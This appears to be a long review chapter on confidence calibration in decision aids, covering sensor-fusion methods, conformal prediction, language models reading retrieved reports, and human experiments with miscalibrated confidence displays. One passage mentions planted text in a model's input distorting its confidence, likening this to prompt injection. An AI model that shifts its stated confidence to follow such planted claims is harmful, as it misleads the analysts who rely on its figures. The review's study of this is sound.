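Suppose the radar gives 8 units of evidence to "vessel" and the camera gives 8 units to "empty sea". Each source then has a belief of 0.8 in its own answer and an uncertainty of 0.2. Averaging the evidence gives 4 units to each class and leaves the uncertainty at 0.2. The table compares this with the case where both sources give 8 units to "vessel".

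| Quantity after fusion | Sources agree | Sources contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, Dempster's rule | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Uncertainty, averaging | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the likeliest class, Dempster's rule | 98% | 50% |
| Probability of the likeliest class, averaging | 90% | 50% |

Averaging avoids the misleading fall in uncertainty, but its uncertainty figure does not respond to conflict at all. For two sources the fused value is

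u = 2u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂)

which depends only on how uncertain each source is, not on which class it supports. Xu and colleagues claim to prove that uncertainty rises for conflicting cases. Their result actually shows that it rises when the added source is more uncertain than the original one, whether or not the two agree. An operator who sees the class probabilities would notice the conflict, but one who sees only "uncertainty 20%" would not.

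The averaging rule also understates confidence when independent sources agree. If two independent sources each give "vessel" a 90% probability, starting from even odds, together they justify about 99%, but averaging gives 90%. Covariance intersection has the same drawback for position estimates.

Xu and colleagues define a separate measure of conflict, which multiplies the distance between the sources' class probabilities by the share of belief that each source has committed. In the example it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51, and it would be zero if the sources agreed. The researchers use it in training, to make the networks agree on ordinary cases, and afterwards to inspect conflicts. A designer could also show it on the operator's screen.

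The new method was trained on ordinary cases from six datasets. For testing, noise was added to some inputs and others were replaced with inputs from a different class. The method classified 84% of altered face images correctly, compared with 62% for the Dempster-based method of Han and colleagues. On unaltered faces the two scored 95% and 92%, so the new method coped much better with the alterations. On videos of human actions, it led by 24 points on altered cases but also by 26 points on unaltered ones, so that advantage does not come from handling conflict.

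There is much less evidence about uncertainty. Xu and colleagues plot its distribution only for the bird dataset, and show that it rises as they add noise to half the test cases. They do not measure calibration or plot uncertainty for clear inputs that contradict each other.

The accuracy gains were less reliable in later work. In *Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict*, Duan, Sun and colleagues (2026) put conflicting cases into both the training and test data, altering all but two of the inputs in each affected case. At the lowest level of conflict, Xu's method was less accurate than an enhanced version of Han's on at least four of the eight datasets, including the small photographs of the MSRC collection (83% against 88%), but it was more accurate on images of land use (54% against 40%).

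Duan and colleagues also criticise evidence-based methods for computing uncertainty from the total amount of evidence without considering how it is spread over the classes. The averaging example has exactly this fault. Their own method calculates uncertainty from the spread, and gives each input a weight proportional to

exp((1 − u)(1 − o))

where u is the input's uncertainty and o is its average disagreement with the other inputs, both between 0 and 1. This has limits too. With only two inputs, the disagreement is the same for both, so it cannot reveal which one is faulty. The formula also never switches an input off. Since the exponential lies between 1 and 2.72, the worse of two inputs always keeps at least 27% of the weight. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Evidential Deep Partial Multi-View Classification With Discount Fusion*, take another route and learn discounts that reduce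 the influence of unreliable sources.

### A separate guarantee for each set of inputs

When a sensor sends nothing at all, the aid at least knows what it is missing. Moayedikia (2026), in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, uses this knowledge to set a separate conformal threshold for each pattern of available inputs. With a promised coverage of 90%, the method works as follows:

1. Developers train the fusion model while randomly dropping inputs, so that it learns to work with any combination.
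2. They sort a set of labelled cases by which inputs are present. Three sensors give seven patterns, from one sensor alone to all three.
3. For each pattern, they find the threshold at which the list of possible classes contains the true one in 90% of cases.
4. In use, the aid checks which inputs have arrived and applies the threshold for that pattern.

Moayedikia compared this on three tasks with using a single threshold for all patterns. One task, on digits, pairs images with recordings of spoken digits, and the other two use text, sound and video.

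| Task | Coverage with one threshold: all inputs / some missing | Coverage with separate thresholds: all inputs / some missing | Average list length: one threshold / separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (10 classes) | 89% / 67% | 89% / 89% | 1.8 / 5.7 |
| Sentiment (7 classes) | 88% / 94% | 89% / 90% | 4.6 / 4.7 |
| Humour (2 classes) | 90% / 95% | 91% / 90% | 1.8 / 1.7 |

Separate thresholds kept coverage close to 90% in every pattern, but the comparison on digits probably overstates their advantage. A single threshold fitted to the same mixture of patterns as the test set would cover about 90% of cases overall, even if it covered some patterns badly. The single threshold in the table covered only 74% overall, which suggests that Moayedikia fitted it to a different mixture, perhaps one with fewer missing inputs.

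The lists are well calibrated but often too long to be useful. On the digit task, the operator would have to choose among nearly six of the ten digits on average. On the humour task, at least 72% of the lists contained both possible answers. The underlying models were only 71% accurate on digits and 61% on humour, even with every input present. An overloaded operator would still have to examine most of these cases herself or decide them with little help.

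The method also needs labelled cases for every pattern. A 90% guarantee requires at least ten cases per pattern, and Moayedikia recommends about 100 for a stable threshold. At 100 cases per pattern, three sensors (seven patterns) need about 700 cases, and ten sensors (1,023 patterns) need more than 100,000. With five or more sensors, developers can group similar patterns, but the guarantee then holds only on average over each group.

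The guarantee also requires new cases within each pattern to resemble the labelled ones. The tests removed inputs at random, but real sensors often fail under particular conditions. If a coastguard camera fails mainly in storms, the remaining radar images will also come mainly from storms, and a threshold fitted to radar images from all weathers may be too low. Moayedikia cites a bound under which the guarantee falls from 90% to 70% if the distributions of labelled and new cases within a pattern differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

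A corrupted sensor is harder to handle than a missing one. A fogged camera, for example, still sends pictures, so the aid counts it as present and applies the threshold for a full set of working sensors. The guarantee then no longer holds.

The method also reports an uncertainty value for each input, which could help an operator see which missing sensor matters most. On digits, the average uncertainty was 0.19 with both inputs, 0.24 with the image alone and 0.37 with the sound alone. These values are in the right order, but they are not probabilities of error. Accuracy with the sound alone was close to chance, so an operator who read an uncertainty of 0.37 as 63% confidence would trust the output far too much.

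### When one good sensor is better than two

A corrupted sensor can do more harm than a missing one. Suppose the camera in the earlier example breaks and its reports become random, but the aid still weights them as if they were right 90% of the time. The camera now contradicts the radar in 50% of cases instead of 26%.

| Camera's report | Share of cases | Displayed confidence | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
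| Agrees with the radar | 50% | 97% | 80% |
| Contradicts the radar | 50% | 69% | 20% |

Overall, the aid displays an average confidence of 83% but is right 50% of the time. Using the radar alone, it would be right 80% of the time and would correctly display 80%. Switching off the camera therefore improves accuracy and calibration. In the contradictory cases, it also raises the displayed confidence from 69% to 80%. This correction is right, but it breaks the principle that confidence should never rise when an input is removed.

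A station could detect this fault without knowing what was in the images by recording how often its sensors disagree. Over 100 independent cases, a disagreement rate of 26% has a standard error of about 4 points, so a rise to 50% would stand out. The rise would not show which sensor had failed, and a change in the weather or in the mix of ships might also cause it.

Mohan (2026), summarizing his own research in *Perception Beyond the Visible*, reports that combining a corrupted sensor with a sound one can give worse results than the sound sensor alone. He describes this as a recurring failure in models that label the objects and surfaces around a robot using a camera and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Sensor failures and misalignment lowered the scores of leading fusion models by 5 to 16 points on panoptic quality, which measures how well a model finds and classifies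 objects and surfaces. He does not give the lidar's score on its own, so these figures do not show how far the models fell below a single sensor.

Mohan's model estimates how unreliable the camera's features are and reduces their weight. Its accuracy fell by 1.2 points under sensor failure, compared with about 5 for a competing model. These results do not show whether either model's confidence fell too. Mohan mentions "calibration drift", but he means that the camera and the lidar have moved out of alignment.

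Ma and colleagues varied how many inputs were noisy, which is closer to the situation of an operator with many degraded inputs. On handwritten digits with the strongest noise, CPM-Nets was right 85 to 91% of the time with one noisy input, 56 to 86% with two, and 22% with three. Adding their penalty did not help with three noisy inputs, where accuracy was 21%. They reported only accuracy for these tests, so it is unknown whether the model's confidence fell by a similar amount. Moayedikia reviewed methods for handling missing inputs and found that none of the studies measured whether confidence stayed calibrated.

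To fill the gap, a study would need to compare average confidence with accuracy as more inputs become noisy. It would also need to identify the noisy inputs in each condition, because accuracy with two noisy inputs varied by 30 points depending on which two they were.

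## Tests of language models that read many reports

Overloaded operators also receive written reports, such as patrol logs, port records and intercepted messages. A language model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, can read many of them faster than a person can, and some military systems now contain one. Suppose the coastguard analyst asks her aid which port a trawler last left. Such an aid typically works in three steps, which developers call retrieval-augmented generation:

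1. A search program picks the stored passages that best match the question, by shared keywords or by similarity of meaning.
2. The software puts the question and these passages into the model's input.
3. The model writes an answer, using the passages and what it learned in training.

The search may return passages that are off topic, on topic but unhelpful, or false. A calibrated confidence figure would have to reflect that.

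### Where the confidence figure comes from

Developers can ask the model to state a confidence between 0 and 100% with its answer. This works even when an organisation can reach the model only through a vendor's service. But the model generates the figure as text, like the rest of its answer, and the method does not ensure that the figure matches how often the model is right.

If developers can see the model's token probabilities, they can use those instead. For multiple-choice questions, *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ozaki, Kato and colleagues, 2024) uses the softmax function to convert the log-probabilities the model gives the options into confidence figures, as an image classifier does with its raw scores. For free-text answers, developers can use a method called P(True), in which they ask the model whether its own answer is true and divide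 the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

A third method measures confidence by the agreement among repeated answers. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) put each question to the model 16 times, with some randomness in the wording of its replies. If 12 of the 16 replies name the same port, the confidence is 75%. One variant subtracts the runner-up's share, so if three replies name another port, the confidence drops to 56%. The method takes 16 times the computing and, like a deep ensemble, gives full confidence to a wrong answer if a false report leads to that answer every time.

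In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested all three kinds of figure on the same questions, with a mixture of helpful, unhelpful and contradictory passages. The table gives the ECE.

| Model | Stated | P(True) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

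Agreement did much better for the two DeepSeek models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, but it did worse than stated confidence for Qwen. It was also poorly calibrated on yes-or-no questions, with an ECE between 0.39 and 0.50 for all four models.

### Adding passages to the right one

The main experiment in *NOVA* isolates the effect of the passages on stated confidence. Liu and colleagues used four sets of general-knowledge questions, three with 800 questions and one with 150. They first gave the model only the passage that holds the answer. Then they added two more passages of one kind, which another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had written to about the same length:

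- irrelevant passages, on an unrelated topic;
- related passages, which share a topic or names with the question but do not answer it;
- contradictory passages, which support a wrong answer.

The table shows results averaged over the four question sets and three positions of the right passage. AUROC measures discrimination, and a value of 0.5 means there is none.

| Passages | Llama-3.1-8B: ECE / AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: ECE / AUROC |
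|---|---|---|
| Right passage only | 0.09 / 0.68 | 0.11 / 0.65 |
| With two irrelevant | 0.16 / 0.55 | 0.12 / 0.61 |
| With two related | 0.14 / 0.58 | 0.13 / 0.60 |
| With two contradictory | 0.49 / 0.50 | 0.49 / 0.49 |

Contradictory passages worsened calibration by far the most. Liu and colleagues plot average confidence for two of the question sets, without listing the values, and report that it stayed about the same when they added contradictory passages. The ECE therefore rose because accuracy fell while confidence did not, as happened with the satellite images under cloud. If three passages name three different ports and nothing distinguishes them, a reader can be right only a third of the time, so confidence should be about 33%. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B produced an explanation that mentioned the conflict, but it gave one of the two false answers with a stated confidence of 80%.

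Irrelevant and related passages instead raised average confidence, although they contained nothing useful. The harm to calibration was much smaller, and for the DeepSeek model it is uncertain. Its ECE rose on all four question sets, but each time by less than Liu and colleagues' margin of error (0.035 for the large sets and 0.08 for the small one). Irrelevant passages raised Llama-3.1-8B's ECE by more than the margin on all three large sets.

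The yes-or-no questions come closest to a test of planted reports because their two false passages always agreed with each other. Such a question has only one wrong answer, whereas false passages about a port, for example, could name different ports. Average ECE on the yes-or-no questions was 0.58 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.63 for the DeepSeek model, the highest of any question set, although the same questions had the lowest ECE when the models saw only the right passage. AUROC was 0.33 and 0.39, so wrong answers tended to carry higher confidence than right ones, and an analyst who sorted the answers by confidence would tend to see wrong ones first.

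Liu and colleagues also ran tests without the correct passage. When Llama-3.1-8B was given only false passages, its ECE was 0.78 and its confidence gave no warning. With only irrelevant or only related passages, its ECE was 0.27 and 0.26 respectively, and AUROC was about 0.7, so its confidence still gave some warning when the evidence was missing.

Removing retrieval could still make an aid worse calibrated. The four models that Liu and colleagues tested had ECEs between 0.42 and 0.52 when a keyword search picked three passages from Wikipedia, and between 0.54 and 0.68 without any passages.

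### Training a model to discount bad passages

Liu and colleagues propose three rules. If passages contradict each other, the model should set them aside, answer from what it learned in training, and state its confidence in that answer. It should ignore irrelevant passages. If no passage helps, it should again answer from its training. They teach these rules as follows:

1. The model answers about 6,000 questions 16 times each. Before every answer, it labels each passage as helpful or not.
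2. A filter discards replies that label a passage wrongly or skip the rules.
3. For each question, the filter keeps the reply whose confidence is closest to the outcome, which means near 100% for a right answer and near 0% for a wrong one.
4. The developers train the model further on 1,945 of the remaining replies.

Averaged over the four models and four question sets, the training lowered ECE from 0.405 to 0.296 and raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.73. Putting the rules in the prompt, with no training, lowered ECE to 0.350, about half as large a reduction, but also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.64. On passages from the Wikipedia keyword search, the training lowered ECE from 0.46 to 0.32. Accuracy rose by one or two points for three models and fell by about five for Llama-3.1-8B.

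An ECE of 0.30 is still large, and the rule for contradictions suits trivia better than operations. When Llama-3.1-8B was retested after training on the example with three conflicting passages, it stated a much better confidence of 10%, but its answer appeared in none of the passages, including the true one. Liu and colleagues accept this trade-off and describe the rule as a conservative fallback for calibration that will not always pick the right source. A coastguard aid's training data would not include where a trawler was last night, so its fallback answer would be a guess. Planting one false report could also make the aid set aside a true one. A display showing which reports disagree would serve the analyst better, for the same reason that a fusion aid should display the conflict between its sensors.

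### Do more irrelevant passages make it worse?

Zhou and colleagues seem to contradict the finding that unhelpful passages harm calibration. They tested two models with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) each, a Llama model on English questions and a Qwen model on Chinese ones. They varied the number of passages and measured the Brier score, for which lower is better.

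| Passages | English: agreement / stated | Chinese: agreement / stated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 / 0.445 | 0.250 / 0.477 |
| Ten unhelpful | 0.192 / 0.139 | 0.261 / 0.441 |
| One good, nine unhelpful | 0.026 / 0.208 | 0.078 / 0.119 |
| One good, 19 unhelpful | 0.028 / 0.042 | 0.075 / 0.124 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that calibration worsens when no passage holds the answer, improves greatly when one does, and hardly changes when ten more unhelpful passages are added to it. The agreement scores for English fit this conclusion, but in Chinese, ten unhelpful passages barely changed the score. Stated confidence scored better with ten unhelpful passages than with none in both languages. In English it improved again when the number of unhelpful passages rose from nine to 19, which is hard to explain as an effect of noise. The conclusion therefore holds mainly for confidence based on agreement.

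The Brier score also depends on accuracy. An aid that is right 97% of the time and always displays 97% scores 0.029, so a score of 0.026 may reflect little more than high accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also left refusals out of these scores, which complicates the comparison. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B refused 3% of questions when given no passages and was right on 41% of those it answered. When given ten unhelpful passages, it refused 36% and was right on 17% of those it answered. The refused questions included more than a third of those it could have answered without passages.

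The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they make different comparisons. Liu and colleagues compare no unhelpful passages with two, while Zhou and colleagues compare nine with 19 and give no calibration score for the good passage alone. Both results would hold if the first few unhelpful passages caused most of the harm. Liu and colleagues' data do not show that harm grows with volume. On two question sets, all four untrained models had a lower ECE with five passages than with three, although the mix of passages may have differed. Zhou and colleagues did not test contradictory passages, which caused the largest errors in *NOVA*.

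More good passages did not reliably help either. With five good and five unhelpful passages, the agreement score improved from 0.026 to 0.010 in English but worsened from 0.078 to 0.150 in Chinese.

### When confidence falls with accuracy

Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *URAG*, added ten randomly chosen irrelevant documents to ten search results. They tested Llama-3.1-8B with several retrieval methods on three multiple-choice tasks. They measured uncertainty by the length of a conformal list, a set of answer options that should include the right one 90% of the time.

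The irrelevant documents made little difference on a programming task, which the model got right 88% of the time without any documents. On the other two tasks, choosing the description of a code change and checking claims made in conversation, most methods became less accurate and produced longer lists. The model had scored only 21% and 47% on these tasks without documents, so it depended on the search. An aid that answers questions about last night's ship movements depends on search even more.

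The lists grew longer as accuracy fell, as a measure of uncertainty should. But if developers refit the threshold on cases that include the irrelevant documents, the lists have to grow whenever accuracy falls to meet the 90% target. They can grow even if the model's own probabilities are as high as before, so this result does not contradict the rise in stated confidence that Liu and colleagues observed.

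Ozaki and colleagues measured confidence from token probabilities in nine models answering medical questions, and found that irrelevant passages rarely raised it. When Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) answered correctly, it gave its chosen option an average probability of 54% with the right passage, 54% with two irrelevant passages added, and 41% with irrelevant passages only. Other models responded much less. Phi-3.5 gave its wrong answers 84% with the right passage and 80% with irrelevant passages only. Llama-3.1-8B gave its correct answers 28% in every condition, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model whose stated confidence rose in *NOVA* is a later version of Llama-3.1-8B, trained to follow instructions. A developer who reads token probabilities and one who asks the model for a percentage could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether irrelevant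 reports inflate confidence.

Text in the input can also distort confidence directly. Nguyen and colleagues showed the model its own confidence figures from a first attempt, but replaced the figure for its top option with a lower one. Accuracy fell and uncertainty rose with most retrieval methods, even though the documents and options stayed the same. They compare this to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions or false claims in text the model reads. A planted report could contain claims about reliability as well as about ships.

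### How far these models are from current ones

Most of these results come from models with seven or eight billion parameters. Ozaki and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion, but those models date from 2023 and 2024. Liu and colleagues left out larger and proprietary models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, because of the cost of training and the lack of access. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A current model may recognise contradictions far better than Llama-3.1-8B, so an ECE of 0.49 cannot serve as an estimate for an aid that an organisation would buy today.

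The tasks were also easier than an analyst's in some ways. Most questions had one short answer, and the input was usually between one and 20 passages. Real reports repeat each other, quote a common source without naming it, and go out of date. An organisation can adapt Liu and colleagues' design to test its own aid on questions with known answers. It would first give the aid only the right report, then add irrelevant, contradictory and copied reports in the numbers that its operators receive.

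## Experiments that vary the accuracy of the displayed confidence

Researchers test how people respond to a wrong confidence figure by writing the aid's answers in advance, keeping the share of correct answers fixed, and changing only the displayed confidence. Most participants are lay people who work online, without time pressure, on tasks that need little training. None of these experiments includes a group that uses the same aid with its confidence hidden, so they can show that one display is worse than another but cannot show that a bad display is worse than none.

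### Confident and hesitant advice

Fregosi and colleagues had 184 people answer 20 logic puzzles with five options each, before and after seeing a simulated AI's answer. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles, and a phrase beside each of its answers described it as highly, moderately or slightly confident. In a pilot study, people working alone were right about 26% of the time, not much better than guessing.

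The researchers call advice "calibrated" if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and "miscalibrated" if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Eight puzzles had calibrated advice, seven had miscalibrated advice, and the remaining five had advice with medium confidence. Calibrated advice raised accuracy by 20 points and miscalibrated advice by 2.

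These labels use "calibration" loosely, since it is a property of groups of outputs, not of single answers. The two sets of puzzles differ at least as much in discrimination. Suppose participants read "highly confident" as 80% and "slightly confident" as 20%. In the first set, every 80% answer is right and every 20% answer is wrong, so discrimination is perfect (an AUROC of 1) and the ECE is 0.20. In the second set the order is reversed, which gives an AUROC of 0 and an ECE of 0.80. The results therefore don't show which of the two changes caused the effect. Neither set resembles an aid whose confidence figures are well ordered but all 15 points too high, a common fault in tests on models.

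In the published results, the comparison between "calibrated" and "miscalibrated" advice is largely one between low and high confidence. Automation bias, which concerns only wrong advice, is 0.46 for both "miscalibrated" and high-confidence advice, with identical margins of error, because wrong advice counts as miscalibrated here only when its confidence is high. For the same reason, it is 0.14 for both "calibrated" and low-confidence advice.

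The experiment still shows how strongly people follow the label. Among participants who were wrong at first and then saw a correct answer, roughly two thirds accepted it if the system was highly confident, but fewer than one in five did if the system was slightly confident. Among those who were right at first and then saw a wrong answer, nearly a third abandoned their own answer when the system's confidence was high, and about one in eight did when it was low. Confidently wrong advice reduced overall accuracy only slightly because participants were seldom right at first. People who are usually right without the aid could lose more accuracy.

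Each puzzle always had the same label and the same place in the sequence, so the comparison is between eight particular puzzles and seven others. Some answers may be easier to recognise as correct once someone suggests them. The results for medium confidence weakly support this explanation. Automation bias was 0.07, lower than with low confidence, but it should have fallen between the values for low and high if only the label mattered. The margins of error overlap, however. Fregosi and colleagues recommend random order and probabilistic calibration for future studies.

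Participants also rated how useful the advice was on a four-point scale. High-confidence advice scored 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87, while "calibrated" advice scored 2.21 and "miscalibrated" advice 2.09. The researchers suggest that people sensed when confidence and correctness did not match. They may be right, but the difference between the calibrated and miscalibrated scores is small, and the puzzles differed too. An organisation that judges a confidence display by operators' usefulness ratings will mostly be measuring their preference for confident advice.

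### Moving the figure by ten points

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) come closer to changing calibration alone in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 people which of three American cities a photograph showed. Participants gave an answer, saw the aid's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then made a final choice. The aid was right on 70% of the photographs for every group, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Individual figures varied by up to 15 points around these averages. The 70% group's average matched the aid's accuracy, though this does not guarantee calibration at every confidence level. The figures were too low overall for the 60% group and too high for the 80% group.

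After ten practice photographs and a questionnaire, participants judged 30 more photographs without learning whether they were right. A second experiment, with 126 new people, added information about the aid's calibration to the practice phase. The table gives the results of both experiments. The switching rates apply to cases where the aid disagreed with the participant's first answer.

| Average confidence shown | Switched to the aid's answer: uninformed / informed | Gain in accuracy: uninformed / informed |
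|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% / 45% | 6.5 / 7.0 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57% / 59% | 11.9 / 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% / 46% | 7.2 / 8.0 points |

People working alone were right on about 65% of the photographs. In the first experiment, those who saw confidence that matched the aid's accuracy were right on about 77%, seven points above the aid's 70%. The other two groups were right on about 72%. Shifting the displayed confidence by ten points in either direction removed most of the benefit of combining a person with the aid.

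Overconfidence made people switch to wrong answers more often, raising the rate that Li and colleagues call misuse from 28% to 41%. Underconfidence made them pass up correct answers more often, raising the disuse rate from 73% to 83%. The disuse rate apparently also counts cases in which the person had already given the correct answer and had no reason to switch. If it counted only rejected corrections, a rate of 73% would mean that people accepted 27% of corrections. Because participants were initially wrong on only about 35% of photographs, they could then have gained at most about nine points, but the group with matching confidence gained 12.

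Few participants noticed the miscalibration. When asked whether the aid was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, only 29% of the underconfident group and 26% of the overconfident group chose correctly, and most thought the displayed confidence was about right. They had little chance of detecting the miscalibration, because they had seen only ten of the aid's answers and were never told whether those answers were correct. Even if they had been told, an accuracy estimate based on ten cases has a standard error of 14 points when the aid is right 70% of the time, which is larger than the miscalibration they would have had to detect.

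### Telling people that the figure is wrong

In the second experiment, Li and colleagues told each group whether and how its aid's confidence was inaccurate. The group with the overconfident aid, for instance, read that their aid was overconfident and such an aid might claim 90% confidence but be right only 70% of the time. Participants had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and confirm that they had understood it. They also learned after each practice photograph whether their answer was right, and at the end how accurate they and the aid had been.

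Recognition improved greatly, to 76% in the underconfident group and 74% in the overconfident group, but decisions did not. The overconfident group switched to wrong answers less often (the misuse rate fell from 41% to 32%), but also rejected more correct ones. Its accuracy gain was 8.0 points instead of 7.2, a difference well within chance. The underconfident group showed no clear change in its decisions.

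Both groups that received the warning followed their aid less than the people with matching confidence did. The warning should have led people to lower the overconfident aid's figures and raise the underconfident aid's figures, and so to follow the underconfident aid more often than before. Participants seem to have treated a fault in the confidence figure as a fault in the predictions. On the questionnaires' seven-point scale, trust in the aid's predictions was 4.4 in both groups, compared with 5.2 and 5.0 among people who had received no warning, even though the predictions were exactly as accurate.

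The warning may also have been too strong, because its example described a gap of 20 points, twice the real one. Someone who took the example literally would have read the overconfident aid's average of 80% as 60%, when the correct value was 70%. That could account for some of the unnecessary caution towards the overconfident aid. It can't explain the underconfident group's results, since their example should have encouraged them to follow the aid more. The warning always came with feedback on the practice photographs, so the experiment does not show the effect of either alone. A table that converts each displayed figure into the correct one would be a more direct remedy, but developers who have such a table can correct the display itself.

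General distrust of an aid affects how people treat every later recommendation. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors each diagnosed 30 cases with a simulated aid and rated their trust in it after every case. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The aid's confidence was calibrated throughout, so the doctors' decisions varied with their trust even though the displayed confidence was accurate. These are correlations, and doctors who distrusted the aid may have differed in other ways, or may just have seen it fail.

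### When overstated confidence helps

People who make poor use of an accurate confidence figure might do better with an inaccurate one. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this idea in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* with four yes-or-no tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and estimating incomes. The average answer of earlier participants stood in for a model's advice and was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074.

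They first recorded nearly 8,000 responses to this advice and found that people left their answer completely unchanged about half the time. From these data they built a model of behaviour with two stages. The first predicts whether a person reacts to the advice at all, and the second predicts how far she moves. They then searched for the display that would give the best final answers according to this model. The displays they considered have the form

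displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α × L + β)))

where L is the log-odds of the original confidence in the recommended answer. With α = 1 and β = 0 the figure stays as it was. A larger α makes the displayed figure rise faster, and a larger β raises the lowest figure the aid can show. For example, with α = 1 and β = 1, an original 50% appears as 73%, 60% as 80%, and 80% as 92%. The recommended answer never changes, and neither does the order of the figures, so this is a test of their numerical level with discrimination held constant.

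The display that the model rated best had a large β, so it rarely showed low confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues tested it on 50 new participants per task in the United States, half of whom saw the original figures instead. Overstated confidence made people respond to the advice more often and improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. With 50 British participants per task, it raised accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. The combined improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

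The explanation lies in how much better the aid was than the people it advised.

| Task | Accuracy of people alone | Accuracy of the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 64% | 90% |
| Cities | 71% | 88% |
| Sarcasm | 73% | 78% |
| Incomes | 70% | 78% |

Anyone who followed the aid on every painting would have scored 90%. Participants kept too many of their own answers, so anything that made them follow the aid more often was likely to help, and the gains were largest on paintings and cities, where the aid was strongest. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the aid was right 70% of the time and people on their own 65%. People who chose when to follow the aid reached 77%, more than they would have scored by always following it. Overstated confidence led people to follow it more often than was helpful. The two results are compatible, because an exaggerated figure improves decisions when people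 rely on the aid too little and it is much more accurate than they are.

That condition is hard to guarantee for an aid with degraded inputs. If fog reduces an aid's accuracy from 90% to 50%, an operator who is right 64% of the time without it should follow it less, yet the transformed display would still encourage her to follow it. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts, and they assumed that people do not adapt to the aid over time.

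The display also suits only decisions in which both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose the coastguard aid reports "empty sea" with a correct confidence of 60%, leaving a 40% chance of a vessel. The analyst's threshold is still 20%, with a loss of 4 units for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. If the display turns 60% into slightly more than 80%, the chance of a vessel appears to be just under 20% and she drops the image. Her expected loss is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 units, compared with 0.6 if she had forwarded it. Developers could instead choose α and β to suit her losses, as Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest for high-risk uses, but the display would then be wrong for a colleague whose losses differ.

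Altering the displayed confidence also raises an ethical objection. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their display can mislead people and say the method is not suitable for practical use. Li and colleagues point out that whoever controls the figure could also use it to steer people into decisions that harm them. Fregosi and colleagues expect exaggeration to be most dangerous in demanding, high-stakes work, although their evidence comes from puzzles. Operators who must answer for a decision have a further reason to object, because they cannot justify it with a probability that the developers altered to influence them.

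### Correcting for how people read probabilities

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tried a correction based on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make decisions under risk. According to the theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher:

perceived probability = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

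With γ = 0.71, which the researchers took from an earlier survey of Americans, people would treat 90% as 79% and 10% as 17%. The correction inverts the formula, so the screen shows a calibrated 79% as slightly more than 90%.

In one part of the experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers. They rated each application, saw the predicted chance of repayment and could then revise their rating. Everyone saw 20 cases with their outcomes. Four groups saw either the raw output of a neural network, a calibrated version, or one of these with the correction for prospect theory. A fifth group saw figures like the corrected ones, but with outcomes chosen at random.

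Calibration reduced the network's ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. It did not change people's stated trust or the correlation between the predictions and their actions. When the researchers added the correction, the correlation rose significantly in both parts, while trust again stayed about the same. People reported clearly lower trust only for the random forecasts.

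An unchanged correlation between displayed confidence and people's actions is weak evidence that calibration makes no difference to decisions, because a correlation does not depend on the level of the figures. Suppose one person sees correct rain forecasts and another sees the same forecasts with ten percentage points added to each. If both become more likely to cancel a picnic at the same rate as the forecast rises, their actions correlate equally well with the forecasts they see, but the second person cancels more picnics than she should. A change in calibration that leaves the order and spacing of the figures almost intact can therefore change many decisions without changing the correlation.

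The benefit of the correction is uncertain for a related reason. It spreads the figures out, and a wider spread raises a correlation even if people respond to each percentage point as before. Nizri and colleagues included the random group to rule out an effect of the figures alone, and its correlation was lower. However, people who see outcomes unrelated to the forecasts have good reason to ignore the forecasts, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the wider spread from that of better understanding. Settling this would require counting how many picnics people cancelled needlessly and how many were rained on. The loan task, which paid small bonuses for good decisions, comes closer to allowing such a test.

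### Learning to correct the figure

The experiments so far gave people few chances to discover that a confidence figure was wrong. Li and Steyvers built their task entirely around this discovery. Each of their 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second, saw the AI's answer about which colour was more common and its confidence in that answer, judged whether the AI was right, and then received immediate feedback. The colours were equally common, so the confidence figure was the only useful information. Each participant did this 50 times, with an AI that was right half the time.

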